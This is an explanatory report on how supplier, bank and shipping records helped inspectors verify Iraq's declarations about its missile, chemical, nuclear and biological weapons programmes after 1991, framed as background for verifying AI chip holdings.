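# Supplier and Export Records in Weapons Verification, from Iraq to the A.Q. Khan Network, and Their Use for AI Hardware

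## Supplier records as evidence of a weapons programme

Procurement data are the records of a purchase, whoever keeps them: enquiries, contracts, bank papers, shipping documents, customs forms and delivery certificates. Weapons inspectors use them to check a government's statements about its weapons programmes. This works best where a programme depended on imports, because the foreign sellers have their own records, which the governments of the exporting countries (the supplier states) can obtain. Procurement data played a large part in the inspections of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and in the investigation of the network through which the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan sold nuclear technology. Any international agreement on AI accelerators, the chips built for the large parallel calculations used to train and run AI models, now raises the similar question of whether sellers' records could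 show who holds how many.

Most of the experience with using supplier records as evidence comes from three inspectorates. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) dealt with Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles from 1991 to 1999. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) took over in 1999 and continued until the Security Council ended its mandate in 2007. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with Iraq's nuclear programme and inspects nuclear activities in most other countries.

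Iraq is the clearest example of why inspectors seek records from suppliers. Between the mid-1970s and 1990, more than 200 foreign suppliers provided major technology, equipment and materials for its chemical, biological and missile programmes, according to UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005). About 80 branches of foreign banks took part in the transactions, and dozens of shipping intermediaries moved the goods. Iraq controlled the records in Baghdad but not the copies held by these suppliers, banks and intermediaries.

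Iraq's own records were a poor guide to its weapons programmes. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed large quantities of banned weapons. It later told the Security Council, in a letter quoted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, that the destruction was "carried out entirely unrecorded". When inspectors asked for other documents, Iraq repeatedly said that they no longer existed or could not be found. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999) recounts that this was often untrue. Inspectors came across the documents themselves, or Iraq changed its position and handed them over.

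### Imposed and consensual inspection

Iraq accepted inspection as a defeated state. Security Council resolution 687 of April 1991 gave it 15 days to declare its missiles and related facilities, and let UNSCOM inspect any other site it designated. Iraq had to disclose everything, UNSCOM had to verify the disclosure, and the banned items then had to be eliminated. In August 1998 Iraq tried to reverse the burden of proof by demanding that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had prohibited items or declare it in compliance. UNSCOM refused, arguing that Iraq controlled access to the most basic information and that reversing the burden would make serious error likely. The Council had also required other governments to give UNSCOM relevant information, which in principle included what their companies had sold to Iraq.

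The IAEA normally verifies a state's nuclear activities only with that state's consent. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, each member without nuclear weapons negotiates an agreement with the agency and accepts its verification measures, called safeguards. The agency's rights are limited to those in that agreement and in any Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives it more information and access. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) classes what another country knows about a state's purchases as "third party information", and the agency receives it only if someone volunteers it.

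In practice the difference was smaller than in law, at least for sellers' records. Some governments did not want to reveal how much help their companies had given Iraq. In January 1999, almost eight years after resolution 687, UNSCOM was still waiting for several of them to answer its questions about Iraq's foreign purchases.

### The paper trail of one purchase

Suppose a state-owned chemical company orders twenty corrosion-resistant pumps from a manufacturer abroad. The pumps are dual-use items, which means they could be used in a prohibited programme as well as for civilian purposes. The table follows the order from enquiry to delivery. It combines the documents that UNMOVIC looked for in Iraq with those in *Common Export Documents*, a guide for exporters by the US International Trade Administration.

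| Step | Documents | What they record | Who has copies outside the buyer's country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiry | Letters, tender, specifications, notes of meetings | What the buyer wanted, including any special adaptation | Every company the buyer approached, even those that refused |
| Offer | Pro forma invoice | Description, quantity, weight, price | Seller |
| Contract | Signed contract, end-user certificate | Agreed goods and terms; stated user and purpose | Seller, licensing authority |
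| Licence | Export licence | Permitted goods, quantity, destination and end use | Seller, licensing authority |
| Payment | Letter of credit, bank transfers | Paying organisation, sums, dates | Seller, seller's bank, intermediary banks |
| Dispatch | Commercial invoice, packing list, insurance papers, export declaration | Value, number of packages, weights, markings | Seller, freight forwarder, insurer, customs office |
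| Carriage | Bill of lading (sea) or air waybill | Shipper, recipient, cargo | Carrier, freight forwarder |
| Transshipment | Cargo manifest | Short description of each consignment | Carrier, port and customs authorities of the third country |
| Delivery | Import declaration, delivery certificate | Arrival, and acceptance by the user | Seller, where the contract called for proof of delivery |

The end-user certificate is the buyer's signed statement of who will use an item and for what. The exporting country usually designs the form and the final recipient fills it in, according to *Introduction to End User / End Use Controls for Exports of Military-List Equipment* (2014), a paper by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. Many governments require a certificate before they issue a licence. It is the easiest document in the trail to falsify because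 the buyer supplies the facts in it. Iraq used a false certificate to obtain several hundred tons of one key chemical from a foreign supplier, and UNMOVIC concluded that licensing based on certificates, without on-site checks, could not fully solve the problem. Even when the certificate is false, the seller's file still has the right quantity, dates and payment, which investigators can use once they connect the named buyer with the real one.

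Bank papers can help to make that connection. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay the seller once the seller presents the agreed shipping documents. In Iraq, the codes on bank accounts, contracts and letters of credit identified the organisation whose budget had paid. This mattered because the chemical weapons programme did its buying under cover of the state oil-refining organisation. Iraq often avoided a paper trail by having intelligence officers pay foreign brokers in cash abroad.

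Transshipment means moving goods through a third country, sometimes to hide their destination. Customs officers use the word only for goods that change from one ship, train or aircraft to another on the way. Transshipped goods leave less detailed records than ordinary exports. *The Role of Transit and Trans-shipment in Counterproliferation Efforts*, Dunne's 2016 guide for the transport industry, explains that the seller of an ordinary export files a declaration about those particular goods. For goods passing through, customs may get only the carrier's manifest, which says far less about each consignment, and neither sender nor recipient is likely to have an office in the country for anyone to look up. The carrier's own computer system often has more detail. Iraq's brokers arranged several transshipments in a row and had the goods delivered to a neighbouring country, where an Iraqi shipping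 company collected them. An inspector using the manufacturer's papers could then trace the goods only as far as a broker, while Iraqis held the papers for the last leg.

Supplier records also become harder to find as they age. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls dual-use exports, has a rule titled *Period of retention* that requires exporters to keep their records for five years from the export or from any later diversion they know of. They may not destroy a record that a government agency has asked for. The Bureau includes notes, correspondence, contracts, invitations to bid and account books among these records, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents* also requires agents and carriers to keep records for five years. When UNSCOM began work in 1991, some of the purchases it needed to trace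 were about fifteen years old, so a seller under a five-year rule could lawfully have thrown the records away.

### Declarations and the material balance

Inspectors compare these records with a state's declaration, which is its formal account of its programmes, holdings or trade. They check whether what the state declared is true (correctness) and whether it declared everything it should have (completeness). Correctness is easier to test because inspectors can use the declaration to decide where to go and what to count. To test completeness, they need leads from outside the declaration, and a seller's invoice for an undeclared item is about as direct a lead as they can hope for. The IAEA began a programme in 1993 to strengthen its checks on completeness, after inspectors had discovered undeclared nuclear material and activities in some states whose declared sites were already under inspection.

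The main tool for comparing declarations with evidence is the material balance:

*Unaccounted for = acquired or made − (used + lost + destroyed) − found*

In a hypothetical case, a state declares that it imported 1,000 drums of a chemical, used 700, lost 50 in a warehouse fire and destroyed 100. Inspectors count 150 drums in storage, which accounts for all 1,000, so the declaration looks sound. Then the supplier states send in their export records, which add up to 1,200 drums, leaving 200 unaccounted for.

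Before the export records arrived, the inspectors had established only one number in that sum for themselves, the 150. A balance that starts from the state's own total can come out at zero even if that total omits a whole shipment. UNSCOM acknowledged that many of its balances for Iraq began from totals Iraq had declared, and that it had not verified all of those totals.

The 200 drums could still be in a hidden store. The state could have used them in undeclared production, in which case inspectors should be looking for the product. The buyer's or seller's books could be wrong, for example because someone cancelled an order after the invoice went out. Or the drums could have leaked, burned or disappeared in a war without anyone recording it. The size of the discrepancy doesn't show which explanation is right, and UNSCOM met most of them. Iraq said that it had "lost" 550 shells filled with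 mustard agent shortly after the Gulf War, and UNSCOM found no trace of them. About 500 aerial bombs stayed in doubt because Iraq had destroyed them too thoroughly for anyone to count the pieces. In July 1998 inspectors found an Iraqi document that put the number of chemical bombs used in the 1980s about 6,000 lower than Iraq had declared. The bombs might still have existed, or Iraq might have been careless in its declaration.

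The significance of a remainder also depends on what is being counted. The IAEA uses an equivalent equation in nuclear plants, starting from the stock at the last inventory. For items that inspectors can count one by one, such as fuel assemblies, the remainder should be zero, and any other result needs investigating. For powders and liquids, some remainder is normal because every measurement has an error. At a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, the agency expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent in the balance. For 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, that is 10 kilograms, which is more than the 8 kilograms that the agency treats as possibly enough for one nuclear explosive.

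Supplier data helped inspectors account for nearly all of Iraq's imported missiles. Iraq declared 819 of them, which came from the Soviet Union according to the Federation of American Scientists. Iraq said it had fired 516 in the war with Iran and 93 in the Gulf War, and had used 77 in tests, training and other activities. UNSCOM watched the destruction of 48. Iraq said it had destroyed the remaining 85 on its own, and inspectors who dug up the remains identified engines from 83. In November 1997 the commission's members accepted that 817 of the 819 were accounted for. UNSCOM called the supplier's data on deliveries and engine serial numbers "essential" to this result. However, the figures for missiles fired rested on Iraqi documents, which independent sources confirmed only in part. The supplier's data also could not help account for missiles that Iraq had built itself. Seven of these appeared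 on an Iraqi list of destroyed weapons, but inspectors found no remains of them. Inspectors could partly account for Iraqi-made warheads by counting an imported ring that each one contained.

### Three uses of the records

In Iraq, inspectors mainly used supplier records to reconstruct past purchases, as with the missiles. Suppliers' data also helped them identify dozens of pieces of chemical equipment that Iraq had not declared, and a supplier's figures for bacterial growth media helped force Iraq to admit in 1995 to a biological weapons programme. Such reconstruction can wait for slow replies from governments, but it establishes only what a state bought. UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities* explains that much of the equipment in Iraq's biological programme came from facilities that had acquired it for legitimate purposes. The sales were honest, and the diversion, meaning the transfer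 to a user or use other than the declared one, happened years later inside Iraq, where no exporter could have recorded it.

Records can also give inspectors notice of current exports. From 1996, Iraq and its suppliers' governments had to tell inspectors about listed dual-use goods before shipment. UNMOVIC stresses that this system provided information and did not license exports. Inspectors learned what was coming, could examine it at the border and could then check where it went. The IAEA also receives reports on exports of equipment listed in Annex II of the Additional Protocol, but only after the goods have left. According to an IAEA profile, one of its nuclear trade analysts compares quantities, dates, and the names and addresses of suppliers and recipients across declarations and trade data. If something suggests an undeclared transfer, the agency takes it up with the state. Notice is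 much less useful without inspectors in the country. Between 1999 and 2002, supplier governments kept reporting their exports to Iraq, but no inspectors were there to follow the goods.

To prompt a seizure, an inspectorate needs the same documents within days. It also needs a government willing to act, because it has no power to stop a ship itself. According to Dunne, customs officers usually screen carriers' data for listed companies, odd routes and inconsistencies, then ask the carrier for more information about any consignment that stands out. Even when a tip includes a container number, they must find one container on a ship that may carry nearly 20,000. Between 1993 and 1995, a middleman working for Iraq's missile establishments bought guidance parts through a chain of private companies and shipped them to a third country. Authorities there intercepted one consignment on its way to Iraq,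 and Iraq then gave UN inspectors the parts from earlier deliveries.

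## How inspectors obtained Iraq's purchasing records, 1991 to 1998

Iraq's chemical weapons programme imported about 95 per cent of its precursors, the chemicals from which it made warfare agents, and the vast majority of its processing equipment, according to UNMOVIC. Three foreign companies sold Iraq about 85,000 artillery shells and more than 50,000 rockets, or the parts to assemble them. Sellers and banks abroad held files on many of these purchases, out of Iraq's reach.

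### Buying under export controls

Until the mid-1980s Iraq had little need to hide what it bought, because no international controls covered dual-use chemical and biological goods or missile technology. Iraqi state bodies opened accounts at the Central Bank of Iraq or the Rafidain Bank, signed contracts directly with foreign suppliers and normally left the shipping to them.

In 1984 a UN mission confirmed the use of chemical weapons in the Iran-Iraq war, and several governments began to require licences to export certain chemicals. From 1985 the Australia Group, an informal association of exporting countries, coordinated these rules and later extended them to equipment. Seven states set up a similar arrangement for missiles in 1987. Iraq later acknowledged that the controls had hampered its weapons programmes. It ran short of precursors and equipment for chemical weapons, and it failed to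 buy fermentation equipment for a dedicated biological weapons plant.

Iraq responded by putting other organisations' names on its orders. The state oil-refining organisation became a front for the chemical programme. The Technical and Scientific Materials Importation Division bought for the biological programme, which also got some laboratory equipment through the ministries of agriculture, oil and health. Where a front inside Iraq was not enough, brokers set up offices in third countries and obtained end-user certificates there. Foreign trading companies then bought from the manufacturer for them, so the manufacturer's records might not mention Iraq. Iraq acquired more than 1,000 tonnes of precursors through such intermediaries.

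The chains were expensive, partly because each stage needed its own accounts at foreign banks. They also left records with more companies in more countries. UNMOVIC wrote of "multiple fingerprints" that survived Iraq's efforts at concealment, although an inspector might need several of them to trace one purchase from start to finish.

Iraq also shifted its orders to countries that had no export controls yet, and bought more of some goods than it needed in case it could not get them later. Overbuying makes purchase records harder to interpret, because a large order may have been stored and never used in a weapon.

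Iraq sometimes bought suppliers, in whole or in part. In 1987 it acquired part of H+H Metalform, a German machine maker that later supplied its missile and uranium enrichment programmes, according to *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, an online case study of illicit nuclear trade from exportcontrols.info. Such an arrangement is very hard to detect without inside knowledge, according to the site. Iraq's use of it is well documented only because of Iraq's later declarations, official British investigations and German court cases.

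### Eight sources of procurement data

UNMOVIC later listed eight sources from which inspectors had obtained procurement data. Three were mainly outside Iraq: the governments of supplier states, the suppliers, and information that governments had collected on Iraq's dealings with middlemen.

At first, inspectors relied mainly on supplier governments, whose data gave them an early picture of what Iraq had acquired and let them test whether its declarations were complete. Inspectors also approached the companies and individuals who had made the sales, sometimes with a government's help. These suppliers could describe what Iraq had asked for, which special adaptations it had wanted and how far each side had carried out the contract. Governments also shared very specific information about contacts between Iraqi agencies, brokers and sellers. This information could connect a trading company in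 a third country with its real customer.

The other five sources required access to Iraq or answers from its government. One was Iraq's own declarations. Iraq knew that inspectors were hearing from its suppliers, but not what they had heard. According to UNMOVIC, this uncertainty led Iraq in many cases to name suppliers that the inspectors had not known about. By contrast, UNSCOM's *Eighth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1994) states that Iraq generally disclosed information about its past programmes only when inspectors confronted it with evidence. The accounts may differ because UNMOVIC was looking back over a longer period, which included the much fuller disclosures after August 1995.

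Equipment and packaging were harder for Iraq to control than documents. Inspectors recorded brands, model and serial numbers, labels and the shipping marks on crates, which often included a code for the end-user. They could then trace an object in a warehouse to its maker without any Iraqi document. Original packaging led them to the company whose sales figures revealed Iraq's imports of growth media.

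Inspectors also searched for documents in the ministries, agencies and companies that had handled different stages of a purchase. The biggest collection came from Iraq itself, which released more than a million pages after General Hussein Kamel, who had run its military industries, left the country in August 1995. UNSCOM's *Disarmament* (1999), the review enclosed with its January 1999 letter, reports that these papers confirmed that Iraq had a project to build a missile propellant plant, which it had denied. Only about 200 of the documents concerned biological weapons, and UNSCOM believed that Iraq had withheld whole categories of records.

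Inspectors visited bank branches in Iraq to examine the accounts of the organisations involved. The account codes were of little use unless inspectors already knew which weapons programme each organisation belonged to and who financed it, so this method worked better once they had learned a good deal by other means. They also interviewed everyone from senior managers to the truck drivers who had moved the goods. UNMOVIC found interviews effective, but they depended on people's willingness to answer. In 1994, staff of the biological programme refused to answer questions about it.

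### The Scud count

The supplier's figures were most useful in accounting for the 819 missiles that Iraq had imported, all Soviet-designed Scuds. Inspectors accounted for 817 of them, but to give that figure much meaning they had to establish that 819 was the right starting number. They received numerous reports that Iraq had also bought Scuds from other countries. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (1995) records that UNSCOM found no evidence of such imports and concluded that there had been none. In 1999 UNSCOM wrote more cautiously that it had no evidence to confirm the reports. A seller can vouch only for its own deliveries, so ruling out other purchases always depended partly on finding no evidence of them.

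The supplier also gave UNSCOM the serial numbers of engines and other components. In 1996 and 1997 inspectors dug up the remains of missiles that Iraq said it had destroyed in secret, and laboratories analysed them. With the serial numbers, inspectors could in principle match a piece of wreckage to a particular delivered missile. That would make it harder for Iraq to count the same wreck twice or to pass off an engine it had made itself as an imported one.

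The same supplier confirmed how many mobile launchers Iraq had imported. Iraq also declared that it had bought ten heavy flatbed trailers suitable for building more launchers, and the seller confirmed the number. Iraq had converted six. Inspectors saw three of the other four, and in November 1997 Iraq announced that someone had stolen the last one. The seller's records proved that the missing trailer had existed but did not help inspectors find it.

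Purchase records also contradicted Iraq's account of its turbopumps, a missile engine component that it could not make. Iraq had ordered 305 from one foreign company, which gave UNSCOM figures for the order and the deliveries. Iraq said that 34 had arrived and that the manufacturer had used up one more in a test, but documents showed that Iraq had received all 35. They also showed that the pumps had arrived six months after the date Iraq gave for first using them. Iraq said that it had melted down or otherwise disposed of practically all of them, but the metal ingots it presented contained traces of only three.

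In another case, inspectors worked out a project's purpose from the equipment Iraq had bought. Iraq insisted for years that its Project 1728 had mainly been developing welding and other techniques for making agricultural pumps. UNSCOM traced more than a hundred machines and other major items acquired for the project and concluded that its real purpose was to build missile engines. Iraq admitted this in November 1995.

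The records for missile fuel were much weaker. Iraq declared that it had imported 818 tonnes of the main fuel and 2,895 tonnes of oxidiser, and that it had secretly destroyed over 500 tonnes of the two, but it provided no documents for any of these figures. Only the banned missiles could use these propellants, so UNSCOM regarded any hidden stock as a sign that Iraq might also have kept missiles. The accounting for the missiles was therefore less certain than the figure of 817 out of 819 suggests.

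### The list of letters of credit

In April 1994 UNSCOM sent a team to Iraq to fill the gaps in its account of chemical weapons purchases. The team obtained a handwritten list of letters of credit, which the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (1994) called a "major breakthrough". Iraq claimed that the list covered every purchase for the chemical programme that involved a letter of credit. Even if that was true, the list left out anything Iraqi officials had bought with cash.

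Some entries on the list described the goods so generally that inspectors could not tell what Iraq had bought, and UNSCOM struggled to get the governments of the alleged suppliers to confirm the transactions. By December 1994 UNSCOM considered the list neither accurate nor complete, but had gained much new data and many new leads. Even a vague entry was worth following up, because the seller and its bank should have had their own records of the deal.

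UNSCOM needed this information both to reconstruct what Iraq had done and to set up long-term monitoring of its dual-use equipment. It could not be sure that its inventory included every relevant reactor vessel or heat exchanger until it knew what Iraq had imported.

By January 1999, UNSCOM had verified the purchase of most of the declared chemical production equipment, using inspections together with contracts and letters of credit from Iraq and its suppliers. It could not verify the equipment that arrived under the latest contracts, in 1988 and 1989, because the suppliers had not provided the information. Iraq was working hardest to get around export controls in those years. Precursors were a bigger problem, because without replies from suppliers UNSCOM could not confirm the purchase of several thousand tonnes, including several hundred tonnes of essential ingredients for the nerve agent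 VX.

These gaps directly affected the material balance. Iraq declared that it had bought or made about 20,150 tonnes of key precursors and used 14,500, which should have left 5,650. It declared only 3,915 tonnes in stock in January 1991. Iraq attributed the difference of 1,735 tonnes to poor records of what suppliers had delivered, what its plants had consumed and what had leaked or spoiled. With delivery figures from the suppliers, inspectors could have tested the first explanation.

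A smaller discrepancy involved about 600 empty bombs that inspectors could not find. Iraq said the bombs had arrived damaged from abroad. If so, the seller might have had a record of a complaint or refund.

### The centrifuge suppliers

The IAEA handled the nuclear inspections through a special unit, the Action Team. The IAEA (1991) reported to the UN Secretary-General that its eighth inspection, in November 1991, followed up information about Iraq's purchases of essential equipment. Much of the work was identifying the manufacturers of uranium enrichment equipment, and the IAEA noted that Iraq persistently tried to conceal them.

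The following month the agency publicly named a number of companies. Most had made equipment for Iraq's centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). Hans Blix, the agency's director general, cautioned that inspectors had identified equipment but did not know whether the companies themselves had supplied it to Iraq, which often bought through intermediaries. A machine's nameplate identifies only its maker, so inspectors needed sales records to learn who had sold it and to whom.

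*Iraq's Bomb*, an inventory by the Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks weapons-related exports, lists 60 machines in Iraq for shaping centrifuge parts. Five of the machines' seven manufacturers were German, and the others were British and Swiss. The German government provided some of the most useful evidence. In early 1992 an inspection team went to Baghdad with detailed German information about components for 10,000 centrifuges. Iraq, which had until then admitted only to research and development on centrifuges, now acknowledged that it had been pursuing enrichment on a production scale.

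By January 1993 the IAEA had a list of 80 apparent suppliers. Iraq had provided half of the names and inspectors had compiled the rest, according to a Washington Times article summarised by acamedia.info. The Iraqis said there might be 10 or 15 more. Maurizio Zifferero, who led the Action Team, was sceptical and wanted Iraq to name everyone who had helped. Over several years his unit systematically checked Iraq's information against supplier, commercial and intelligence records, according to *Preventing Illegal Exports* from exportcontrols.info.

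The checking still missed how much Karl Heinz Schaab, a centrifuge specialist, had helped Iraq. In 1993 a German court convicted him of illegally exporting centrifuge rotors to Iraq, which at the time counted as a minor offence. According to exportcontrols.info, Iraq revealed the extent of his help only after Hussein Kamel's defection. Germany reopened its investigation in late 1995 after receiving new information. An expert who gives advice in person may leave no commercial record except a payment, without the invoices and customs forms that a shipment of rotors produces.

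### What supplier governments would share

At the end of 1994 UNSCOM described some supplier governments as "very forthcoming", while others had yet to reply. By April 1995 its inquiries had taken considerable time, and it was still waiting for several answers about missile purchases. In most cases the replies it had received supported Iraq's later declarations. Governments that did not reply may therefore have delayed the confirmation of true declarations as often as they helped hide false ones.

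UNSCOM could not confirm all of Iraq's purchases with suppliers. In 1984 Iraq had signed contracts for 115 BADR-2000 missiles and for factories to produce their motors. Iraq said it never received the missiles, but UNSCOM could not verify Iraq's account of the project with the original supplier government. Most but not all governments whose companies had sold Iraq major engine components helped UNSCOM check those sales. UNSCOM also reported that many requests about empty chemical munitions had not produced the information it needed.

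UNMOVIC blamed such gaps on reluctance to reveal past help to Iraq, but companies may also have feared prosecution. In *German Companies' Deliveries to Areas of Tension*, published by the Institute for Science and International Security, a lawyer who defended Schaab and the managing directors of two machine makers recalled that most of the German criminal proceedings were dismissed and only a few trials ended in notable prison sentences. A company could not have known this in 1992, when opening its files to inspectors might have meant handing evidence to a prosecutor. Brokered sales were hard to trace even for a cooperative government, because its records might show an export to a different country.

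How much the willing governments shared depended largely on confidentiality, and they released their most sensitive procurement information only once they were satisfied that the inspectorate could protect it. Secrecy also helped the inspectors in Baghdad, because Iraq could not tailor its declarations to evidence it had not seen.

UNMOVIC continued to protect its sources after the inspections ended. It deliberately left the names of supplier countries, companies and individuals out of its published chapter on the history of Iraq's procurement, although it had written the chapter from Iraq's own 2002 declaration. It gave no reason, but the most likely one is that governments would be less willing to help future inspectors if UNMOVIC exposed them. Publication would also have embarrassed the many suppliers who had not known what their goods were for. As a result, readers cannot tell which governments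 helped and which refused. The anonymity did not fully protect the companies, because an Iraqi weapons dossier named 80 German firms shortly before the 2003 war, according to Deutsche Welle.

### How much depended on the Security Council

The Council's backing mattered most inside Iraq, where inspectors could not otherwise have searched ministries, gone through bank accounts or excavated destroyed missiles. Of all the countries that have sought nuclear weapons illicitly, only Iraq has described its purchasing methods in detail, and it did so because the Council forced it to. Iraq also wanted the Council to lift trade sanctions, a decision that depended partly on what UNSCOM reported. In October 1994 Iraq threatened to stop cooperating unless the Council responded favourably to UNSCOM's latest report. The Council rejected the threat, and Iraq did not carry it out.

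UNSCOM concluded that, despite legal compulsion, Iraq had "very substantially misled" it during its first four years, and it had to withdraw favourable findings based on Iraq's declarations. Iraq tended to admit more when inspectors showed that they already knew something. It denied dealing with one supplier of missile guidance parts, then admitted to extensive dealings once UNSCOM produced its information. It also denied that an imported precision radar had tracked tests of banned missiles. Under questioning, it conceded that the radar had been at the test site, then that technicians had been adjusting it on the day of the launches, and finally that it had been switched on and pointed at the missiles.

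UNSCOM needed outside evidence to make its legal powers in Iraq effective, but it had much less power over the people who held that evidence. When a government did not reply, UNSCOM could do little more than ask again and report the gap. The Scud count succeeded because the supplier cooperated and inspectors had the right to dig up the wreckage. For chemical weapons, inspectors had the same rights in Iraq but less help from abroad. By January 1999, UNSCOM believed it had taken its investigation of chemical purchases as far as it could on its own and could go further only with the full cooperation of the former suppliers.

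## The growth media imports that exposed Iraq's biological weapons

Suppliers gave UNSCOM more help when it investigated Iraq's biological weapons, and several opened their sales files. The most important files concerned complex growth media, the nutrient mixtures in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts to identify infections, but Iraq imported about 39 tonnes in 1988. Inspectors could find only 22 tonnes, and Iraq's failure to explain the rest helped force it to admit in July 1995 that it had produced biological warfare agents.

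### A civilian plant in the desert

In spring 1991 Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons. That August it admitted to military research on bacteria at Salman Pak, near Baghdad, but denied that it had produced agents in bulk or put them into weapons. It still gave much the same account in March 1995, claiming that the whole programme had consisted of ten people, who had produced ten basic research papers.

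Iraq's main biological weapons plant was Al Hakam, which it built in the desert about 60 kilometres from Baghdad between March and December 1988. Foreign companies had largely designed and built Iraq's chemical weapons complex, and their presence had exposed its purpose. UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* suggests that Iraq learned from this. Iraq let no foreign contractors near Al Hakam and ordered the plant's equipment in the names of other organisations. The coalition did not bomb Al Hakam in 1991 because it did not know what the plant was.

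Iraq told inspectors about Al Hakam in May 1991, describing it as a civilian facility. They first visited that September and noticed air defences around the perimeter and bunker-style buildings set far apart. They also saw a weak economic case for the plant's supposed products, which included protein for animal feed. But Iraq had cleaned its biological sites, rearranged equipment and removed records before any biological inspectors arrived. Samples from Al Hakam tested negative, and the inspectors assumed nobody would handle dangerous bacteria in a plant with so few safety features. Iraq later explained that it had accepted a moderate risk of contamination. UNSCOM made only one limited inspection there in 1992 and another in 1993.

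Other governments also gave UNSCOM the locations of suspected biological weapons sites. These locations did not include Al Hakam, and none of the sites inspectors visited because of these tips turned out to be part of the programme.

### The drums at Al Hakam

A team that worked in Iraq from 20 June to 12 July 1994 found growth media in a warehouse at Al Hakam, where Iraq had declared in 1991 that there were no complex media. *Annotation to Germ Gambits* (Smithson, 2011), the source notes to a history of these inspections, quotes the label on barrels from the British company Oxoid: "URGENT Medical Supplies, TSMID, Ship via Istanbul, Letter of Credit 21788".

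The label showed inspectors the seller, the buyer, part of the route and the letter of credit number. The description "medical supplies" matched Iraq's cover story, and some smaller boxes had the address of the Ministry of Defence's medical directorate. Neither marking explained why the media were at a plant that supposedly made animal feed.

The Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division (TSMID) officially belonged to Iraq's Ministry of Trade. UNMOVIC's *The Biological Weapons Programme* cites an Iraqi directive of January 1986 that made TSMID the "civilian cover" for the Technical Research Centre, which the security services then controlled. The centre provided TSMID's staff, who reported to the centre's finance and administration department. In mid-1987 the biological weapons programme moved to the centre, and TSMID began paying for the programme's foreign purchases. A foreign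 seller would have seen only a trade ministry office that bought scientific supplies. By the end of 1994 inspectors had learned that most of TSMID's imports were for the centre, so they could treat its name on a crate or invoice as a lead.

Inspectors also broke the code that the division used to number its purchases. If they found a document from purchase number 96 of 1989, Smithson explains, they knew that the division had made at least 95 others for the biological programme that year. This gave them a rare way to detect omissions from Iraq's own papers. UNMOVIC later did the same with serial numbers in a ledger of letters of credit that Iraq handed over in 2002, and worked out that 69 purchases were missing for 1983, 56 for 1985 and 14 for 1987.

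The ledger did not cover small orders, including some media, which Iraq paid for by transferring money to its embassies. The share of biological purchases paid for this way rose steadily between 1987 and 1990. In 1990 a different body, the Technical Consultative Committee, resumed significant imports for the programme. An inspector who looked only for the Import Division's name would have missed the Committee's imports.

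### Requests that named companies

In October 1994 the Washington Post reported that UN teams had found no trace of a capacity to produce biological weapons. Two UNSCOM staff members told the commission's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, that they would resign unless biological inspections became more frequent and intensive. That autumn the commission reviewed all its information and tried to compile a material balance for Iraq's biological equipment and growth media, according to FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, a chronology compiled from UN reports. The review strengthened the suspicion that Al Hakam had produced warfare agents. Inspectors then interviewed more than 50 Iraqis.

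UNSCOM also needed information from the sellers. In early 1992, Ekeus had written to many governments asking for any information about banned weapons in Iraq. He received little on biology because most governments assumed that exports of growth media and fermenters, vessels for growing bacteria, had been legitimate. This time he wrote to the ambassadors of France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland and the United Kingdom and named companies in each country, which made the request harder to ignore. The letters probably went out in December 1994, the date given for such requests in JTA's *Israeli Intelligence Helped U.N. Obtain Iraqi Confession* (1998), a news agency's summary of a New York Times investigation.

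In February 1995 UNSCOM told Iraq it had concluded that the country had produced biological weapons and had built Al Hakam to make them. Iraq flatly denied this.

In the first week of April the inspector Rod Barton visited Oxoid at its manager's invitation and read the company's sales file on Iraq. Barton and another inspector, Richard Spertzel, also went to Fluka, which opened its files on growth media sold to Iraq in 1988 and 1989. Chemap, a Swiss company that had sold Iraq a fermenter, gave them a report on other fermenters it had refused to supply. In late June the Danish company Niro provided the model and manufacturing numbers of two industrial dryers. It also had the paperwork for four more, which the Import Division had ordered but Niro had declined to sell. Employees of Iraq's Military Industrialization Commission had approved that order, which was hard to reconcile with a civilian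 purchase.

Inspectors had less success when they visited a German company they suspected of making part of a device for dispersing biological agents. The company refused to cooperate, even when they showed it a telex with Iraq's order.

### Almost 200 years of hospital supplies

UNSCOM published its case on 10 April 1995 in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (1995). By then Iraq had acknowledged that the Import Division bought very large quantities of growth media in 1988. It said the division had bought the media on behalf of the Ministry of Health for use in hospital diagnostic laboratories.

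Iraq's own figures made this hard to believe. It had declared that all its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms of such media a year between 1987 and 1994. In 1988 alone the division had imported nearly 39,000 kilograms:

*39,000 kg ÷ 200 kg a year = 195 years*

The manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four to five years. In five years the hospitals would have used at most one tonne, leaving about 38 tonnes past its guarantee.

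Inspectors then compared the purchase with what was left. They found about 22 tonnes in storage, still in large packages:

*39 tonnes imported − 22 tonnes found = 17 tonnes unaccounted for*

Iraq said it had distributed the 17 tonnes of growth media to hospitals in 1989, in the original packages, and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the Gulf War, along with the records of its distribution and use. According to Iraq, hospitals in regions without riots, such as Baghdad, had received none. Nobody had tried to resupply the affected hospitals, although Iraq still had large amounts of the same media in good condition. At the declared rate of use, 17 tonnes would have supplied all the country's hospitals for at least 85 years.

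Iraq had at first supported part of this story with documents that appeared to show that a Ministry of Health store had received the media and sent some to regional health centres. Iraq then admitted that the documents had been "recreated" and said that it no longer had any of the originals. UNSCOM rejected Iraq's accounting. If it had accepted the claimed loss, no media would have been left unaccounted for.

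The packages were also too large for hospital use. Media spoil quickly once opened, so suppliers normally sell diagnostic media in packs of 0.1 to 1 kilogram. Iraq's came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. One of the largest drums held at least six months' supply for all of Iraq's hospitals.

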